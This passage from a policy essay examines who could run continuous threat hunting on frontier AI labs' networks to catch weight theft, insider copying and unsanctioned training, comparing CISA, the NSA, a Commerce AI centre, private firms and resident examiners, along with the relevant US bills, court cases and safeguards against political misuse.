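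Hunters could also stay off the machines that hold the weights, so that an attacker who took over their tools would still have to get past the lab's own controls to reach a copy. This would make them relatively little worse at catching outsiders, who have to cross the rest of the network first, but much worse at catching employees and agents who work with the weights every day. They also couldn't look for unsanctioned training unless the lab sent them job schedules and chip readings from those machines.

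Resident hunters, who work inside the lab, need no remote link that an attacker could steal. They can also ask a colleague why somebody logged in at three in the morning. But a week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed at all hours takes about five people, and doing that at five labs would take 25. Comparing labs would also be slower. Resident hunters are also insiders, as Edward Snowden was at the NSA, so a lab would have to monitor them as closely as its own staff.

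Outside testing could find flaws in the platform before an attacker does, without reducing what the hunters can see. After its faulty update, CrowdStrike hired two companies to review its code. It also began sending new rules to small groups of machines first and letting customers decide when to receive them. However, a lab that waits a day for a new rule goes a day without looking for that threat. The lab could install new rules on office laptops immediately and on training machines after a trial.

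Testers can miss things, and a platform that passes a test may later receive a malicious update. Testers also need access of their own. In CISA's 2024 red-team test, the team got in through a backdoor that an earlier outside security test had probably left behind. Any agreement to test the hunters' platform should require the testers to remove their tools afterwards and somebody else to check that they did.

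A lab worried mainly about foreign hackers could start with resident hunters who search read-only logs on its premises and have no access to the machines that hold the weights. The hunters would still have most of their chances to catch an intruder before it reached the weights, and an attacker who compromised one lab's system would gain no direct route into another's. A government that suspected the lab's own management would find this far too weak, because the lab would still control the records.

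## Who would run the programme, and under what law

No US law appears to give outsiders a standing right to search a frontier lab's network for intruders. Outsiders gained other kinds of access in 2026, mostly to models and labs' safety policies. The operator would need the lab's agreement or an act of Congress to start a hunting programme.

### The access outsiders have now

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with models that are unusually good at hacking. Once the director of the NSA has decided that a model qualifies, its developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The conditions of that access include confidentiality and protection against insiders. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

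The administration reportedly finished a detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Democrats were still pressing for answers about it in October, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes how OpenAI had already agreed in June, under pressure from the administration, to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal procedure.

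*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The administration asked the labs to pause this work, partly because China might steal it. VandeHei names no sources for the account of the NSA's reviews. If it is correct, officials have considerable control over which models labs release, though reviewing a model is different from searching a lab's network.

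In September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that included outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Deadlines followed in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum standards for its technical controls a month later. No deadline applies to the auditors' work. A lab could ask its auditor to search for intruders, but the published commitments don't require it.

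California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and that from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours. California counts a theft of weights as reportable only if it leads to death or injury. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits are too infrequent to replace a continuous search.

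### The candidates

The table compares five possible operators. The last, resident examiners, could work for an existing agency or a new one.

| Operator | Main strength | Main weakness | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Already hunts on many networks it doesn't own | Budget cuts, and probably little experience with AI clusters | Answers to an administration that may want other things from the labs |
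| NSA | Large staff and secret knowledge of foreign hackers | Works mostly out of public view | Could use what it finds for espionage |
| Commerce Department's AI centre | Knows the models and already works with the labs | Small budget and no permanent leader | Its department also promotes US industry |
| Private security firm | Experienced hunters whom a lab can hire today | Lacks many of the government's secret indicators | Depends on the lab for its fees |
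| Resident federal examiners | Know the lab and can question its staff in person | Congress would probably have to create and fund the programme | May grow too close to the lab or hope to work there |

CISA has the most relevant experience. Federal law already lets it send a hunting team to a private company that asks for help with an actual or potential incident, so a lab could invite CISA to run a single hunt now. A permanent programme would need its own legal basis and funding, because the statute for CyberSentry, CISA's continuous monitoring programme, covers operators of industrial control systems.

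The NSA's supporters point to its skill. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the best models and handle a sudden crisis in encryption. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters in Maryland. But searching a company's network is a different job from testing models or breaking codes. The NSA's main advantage in hunting is its knowledge of foreign hackers, which it could share with a CISA team, as intelligence agencies already do for CyberSentry.

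The main objection is that the NSA also spies. It uses undisclosed software flaws to break into foreign networks, so if its hunters found such a flaw in a lab's software, the agency might prefer to keep it secret. Its secrets can also be stolen. In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread around the world with the help of a hacking tool stolen from the NSA. Foreign customers might leave a lab if they thought the agency could read their conversations with the lab's models. These are good reasons to keep the NSA's own staff out of the labs, even if other hunters use its information.

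The Commerce Department's centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests models before release under an agreement described in the CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Reverses Course, Increasing Oversight of AI*. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) reports, citing two anonymous former officials, that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think closer contact with the president might bring it more money and influence.

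The centre has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months. The one before lost the job within days of being hired in April. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to its science and cybersecurity chiefs.

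Funding would also be a problem. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each hunter cost $300,000 a year, an invented figure, the 25 people needed to keep one desk staffed at all hours in each of five labs would cost $7.5 million a year, or three-quarters of the centre's budget, before any equipment.

A private firm could start soonest, but a lab that dislikes its findings can hire another. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the firm and setting its fee, which the lab would pay. The firm may also have ties to one of the lab's competitors. Mandiant belongs to Google, and Microsoft, which sells EDR software, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

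### The embedded-examiner plan and the bills in Congress

The proposal closest to continuous outside hunting is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy document from November 2026. It has no named author, so readers can't judge who would support it or what interests they have. It would place a team of federal examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. While the company is still building a model, the examiners would check whether safeguards protect it from theft and misuse.

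Government scientists and security agencies would first have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. Examiners would then measure labs against these standards. The plan limits the examiners to national security and excludes content moderation and business decisions from their remit.

"Full access" could include network records, but the plan doesn't mention them or choose an agency to employ the examiners. To turn the plan into a hunting programme, Congress would have to add hunters who know how to search logs and give them the right to do so.

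The document compares the examiners to Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those staff represent the customer, and the Pentagon can refuse a weapon if the factory hides a fault. The government has less of that power over a lab, because most of the lab's customers are outside the government.

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Obernolte (2026) introduced in the House of Representatives in July, relies on private verifiers. It would apply most strictly to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each of these developers would hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess the developer's precautions continuously and report at least every six months. On request, the developer would have to give the verifier access to the records, staff and systems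 it reasonably needs.

These provisions could support hunting, though the bill doesn't specifically require it. A lab's safety framework would have to cover the security of its weights, and the verifier would judge whether the framework was adequate. The Commerce Department could therefore include regular searches for intruders in its minimum requirements for assessments. A verifier without hunters could subcontract the work to a security firm. But access on request would be slower than a standing connection, and could reveal to the lab's staff what the verifier was looking for.

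A developer would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Unlike California's law, the bill would require this even if no one had been harmed. But a lab that rarely searches its logs will find fewer thefts to report, so the reporting requirement works best if labs are also required to search for them.

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this provision targets. OpenAI supports the independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). After the attack on Hugging Face, one congressman wanted to add rules on containing AI systems and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment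 language in FRONTIER Act*). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

In the Senate, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. It would also create a board to recommend security measures and develop ways for labs to assess the risk from staff who have access to their models. Neither measure would let the NSA search a developer's network. If the NSA received its own copy of the weights, they could be stolen from the agency as well as from the developer.

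Advocates disagree about who should do the checking. In *Governing Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants government examiners first, with private verifiers assisting only once their market is strong enough to resist the industry's influence. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for compulsory, independent audits. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue that established practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face attack, and that new law should build on them. Good monitoring by a lab also gives outside hunters better records to search.

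### What the law allows on a private network

A lab's consent is the simplest legal basis. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to have a warrant or permission before it searches a company's private premises or files. A lab could give permission in a contract that lists the systems, the kinds of search and an end date. But it could withdraw permission just when its managers had something to hide. And if officials could delay the lab's next model, a court might doubt that the lab had consented freely.

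The president probably couldn't make hunting compulsory without authority from Congress. Just Security, a legal and policy website, argues that the June order could not lawfully have created a licensing system without that authority, and the same reasoning should apply to compulsory hunting.

Even if Congress authorised surprise searches, labs could challenge them in court. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused them entry. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), it allowed mine inspections without a warrant because mining was dangerous and a detailed law governed the inspections. By *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court had recognised only four industries as regulated closely enough for this exception: alcohol, firearms, mining and car scrapyards.

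Congress could argue that frontier AI belongs on that list, or let labs challenge the programme before a judge when it begins. A single challenge to the overall rules would still allow no-notice hunts, but a challenge to each search would warn the lab in advance. Using a private firm wouldn't avoid the issue, because courts generally treat a firm that searches on the government's instructions as part of the government.

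The federal Wiretap Act also generally forbids intercepting the contents of messages in transit unless one party has consented. It makes exceptions for companies protecting their own services and for investigators whom a system's owner invites to watch an intruder. California, where several leading labs are based, requires everyone's consent for confidential communications. Employers can usually get employees' consent through a login notice, but that doesn't cover outsiders who write to those employees.

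Customers' conversations with a model are legally harder to handle, because another federal law restricts what companies that provide communication services to the public may give the government. It isn't settled how far that law applies to chatbots. A hunter looking for stolen weights could avoid most of this difficulty by searching logins, programs and traffic volumes instead, but it couldn't then look for distillation, which shows up in customers' accounts.

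The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these obstacles. It lets a private company monitor its own network, or another company's with written consent, and share signs of an attack with the government. It also protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over the monitoring and sharing. A private security firm hunting at a lab could rely on this law, but federal hunters would need another legal basis to do the monitoring themselves.

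The law is also poorly suited to unsanctioned training. It concerns threats to a computer system's security, such as an unauthorised attempt to copy its data. A training run that the lab's own management ordered would probably not count as such a threat, even if it broke an international agreement.

The law's protections are due to expire on 11 December 2026. They lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, and a stopgap funding bill extended them in September (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Business groups want Congress to renew them through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Their best hope is the annual defence bill, because Congress almost always passes it (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information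 sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

If the protections lapse again, a lab could still hire hunters and share their findings, but its lawyers would have more reason to advise against sharing. A programme meant to run for years can't depend on an extension of a few months.

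### Defender or regulator

A lab will tell a defender things it would hide from a regulator. It has good reason to show its worst-protected machines to hunters who can only help, but if those hunters can also fine it or stop a model's release, its lawyers will want to check every answer first. The 2015 law addresses this problem by largely barring agencies from using shared threat information to regulate a company's lawful activities.

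Bank examiners perform both roles and rely on confidentiality to keep banks sharing information with them. Federal examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs, and they work inside the largest banks all year. Neither the examiners nor the bank may normally publish the findings. A bank can also show examiners confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from others.

This secrecy can hide weak supervision. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Like OpenAI's on-call staff, the supervisors had noticed important problems but done too little about them.

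Nuclear inspectors depend more on a right of access than on the operator's goodwill. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at working power plants, where the operator must give them an office. The commission's rules give inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The operator accepts these terms as a condition of its licence. The commission publishes most of its inspection reports.

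Resident inspectors can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor's lid in one place, even though inspectors had been resident there for years. A lab would be harder to inspect, because its software changes every day and much of what matters can't be seen by walking around the building.

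Separating defence from inspection looks better for AI labs. A defensive team could hunt for foreign hackers with the lab's consent and have no power to punish the lab. Examiners with legal authority could check training runs and the lab's safeguards. The defenders would pass on only what a written rule required, such as a confirmed theft of weights or strong evidence of a forbidden training run.

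American aviation has a similar division. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally can't use those reports to punish them unless they involve an accident or a crime. At a lab, separate teams would cost more, and the examiners might miss a clue that the defenders had seen, but a combined team might see less in the first place.

### Who receives the findings

When hunters discover an intruder, they have to tell the lab's security staff immediately. If the evidence points to senior managers, the hunters should report it to someone those managers don't control. The September accord's signatories aim to convene committees of independent board members by the end of January 2027, and these committees could receive such reports. If the board might be involved too, a government official would be a safer choice.

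Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would send each assessment to the Commerce Department and the lab at the same time. The lab could redact the public version to protect trade secrets or security, but not the department's copy. This would have helped the outside researchers at OpenAI, who worried that harsh criticism might discourage future invitations. The verifiers would also have to describe any important limit on what they could see.

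The government could misuse findings that have nothing to do with theft. Hunters might come across an employee's medical problem, a plan to lobby against a new law or evidence of a minor crime. The FRONTIER Act would exempt assessments from public-records requests, and federal employees who leak companies' trade secrets already face prison. Neither rule stops one agency from passing information to another. A hunting law would need a short list of permitted uses, a deadline for deleting information not needed for those uses and a record of every search for an independent inspector to review.

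Whistleblowers need separate protection, because hunters could easily mistake them for thieves. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a serious incident confidentially. The Commerce Department "may" review these reports, but it would be required to review only those from developers. The official summary of the bill doesn't mention protection from retaliation. ARI's letter asks Congress to consider whistleblower protections but leaves them out of its minimum demands. Hunters could report suspicious copying by staff to an independent lawyer before naming anyone to the lab, unless model weights were leaving the network at that moment.

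### Political misuse

A government that dislikes a lab could use hunters to search for embarrassing material or slow the lab's work. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the White House as intervening with individual AI companies without clear rules. Jay Clayton leads the task force that negotiates with the labs. As director of national intelligence, he also oversees the NSA. If the NSA ran the hunters as well, one official could influence both what the government asked of a lab and what it learned from inside.

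The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers include safeguards that a hunting law could borrow. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to give reasons and tell Congress. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding of danger. The developer could ask for a quick hearing and appeal to a court. A hunting law could similarly give hunters access to a lab's network for a fixed term and allow a judge to end it.

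These limits work only if someone notices abuse. Secrecy hides a hunt from the intruder, but it would also make political misuse harder to detect. At each lab, a senior employee with a security clearance could see the searches afterwards, and an inspector from outside the operating agency could check a random sample.

### Labs outside the United States

A US programme would have no automatic right to search a foreign lab. It couldn't look for unsanctioned training in China without an agreement, and China is unlikely to accept American hunters unless it can send its own to US labs. The problem also arises inside American companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, so US officials searching its staff's records there would have to deal with British privacy law.

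Allied governments could run their own hunts and exchange indicators, as they already share information about state hackers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found four measures that recur in US state and foreign laws for frontier developers, including a requirement to maintain a safety framework. The EU can also demand access to models to evaluate them. Governments could use these common rules to compare labs' precautions, but the rules don't give them the right to hunt on a lab's network.

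Sharing would still require trust. Conner notes that it was unclear in October whether the unpublished US framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. Allies that can't agree on access to a model will probably find it harder to agree on access to the network that holds its weights. A short list of attackers' addresses would be easier to exchange, because it would reveal little about the lab where hunters found them.
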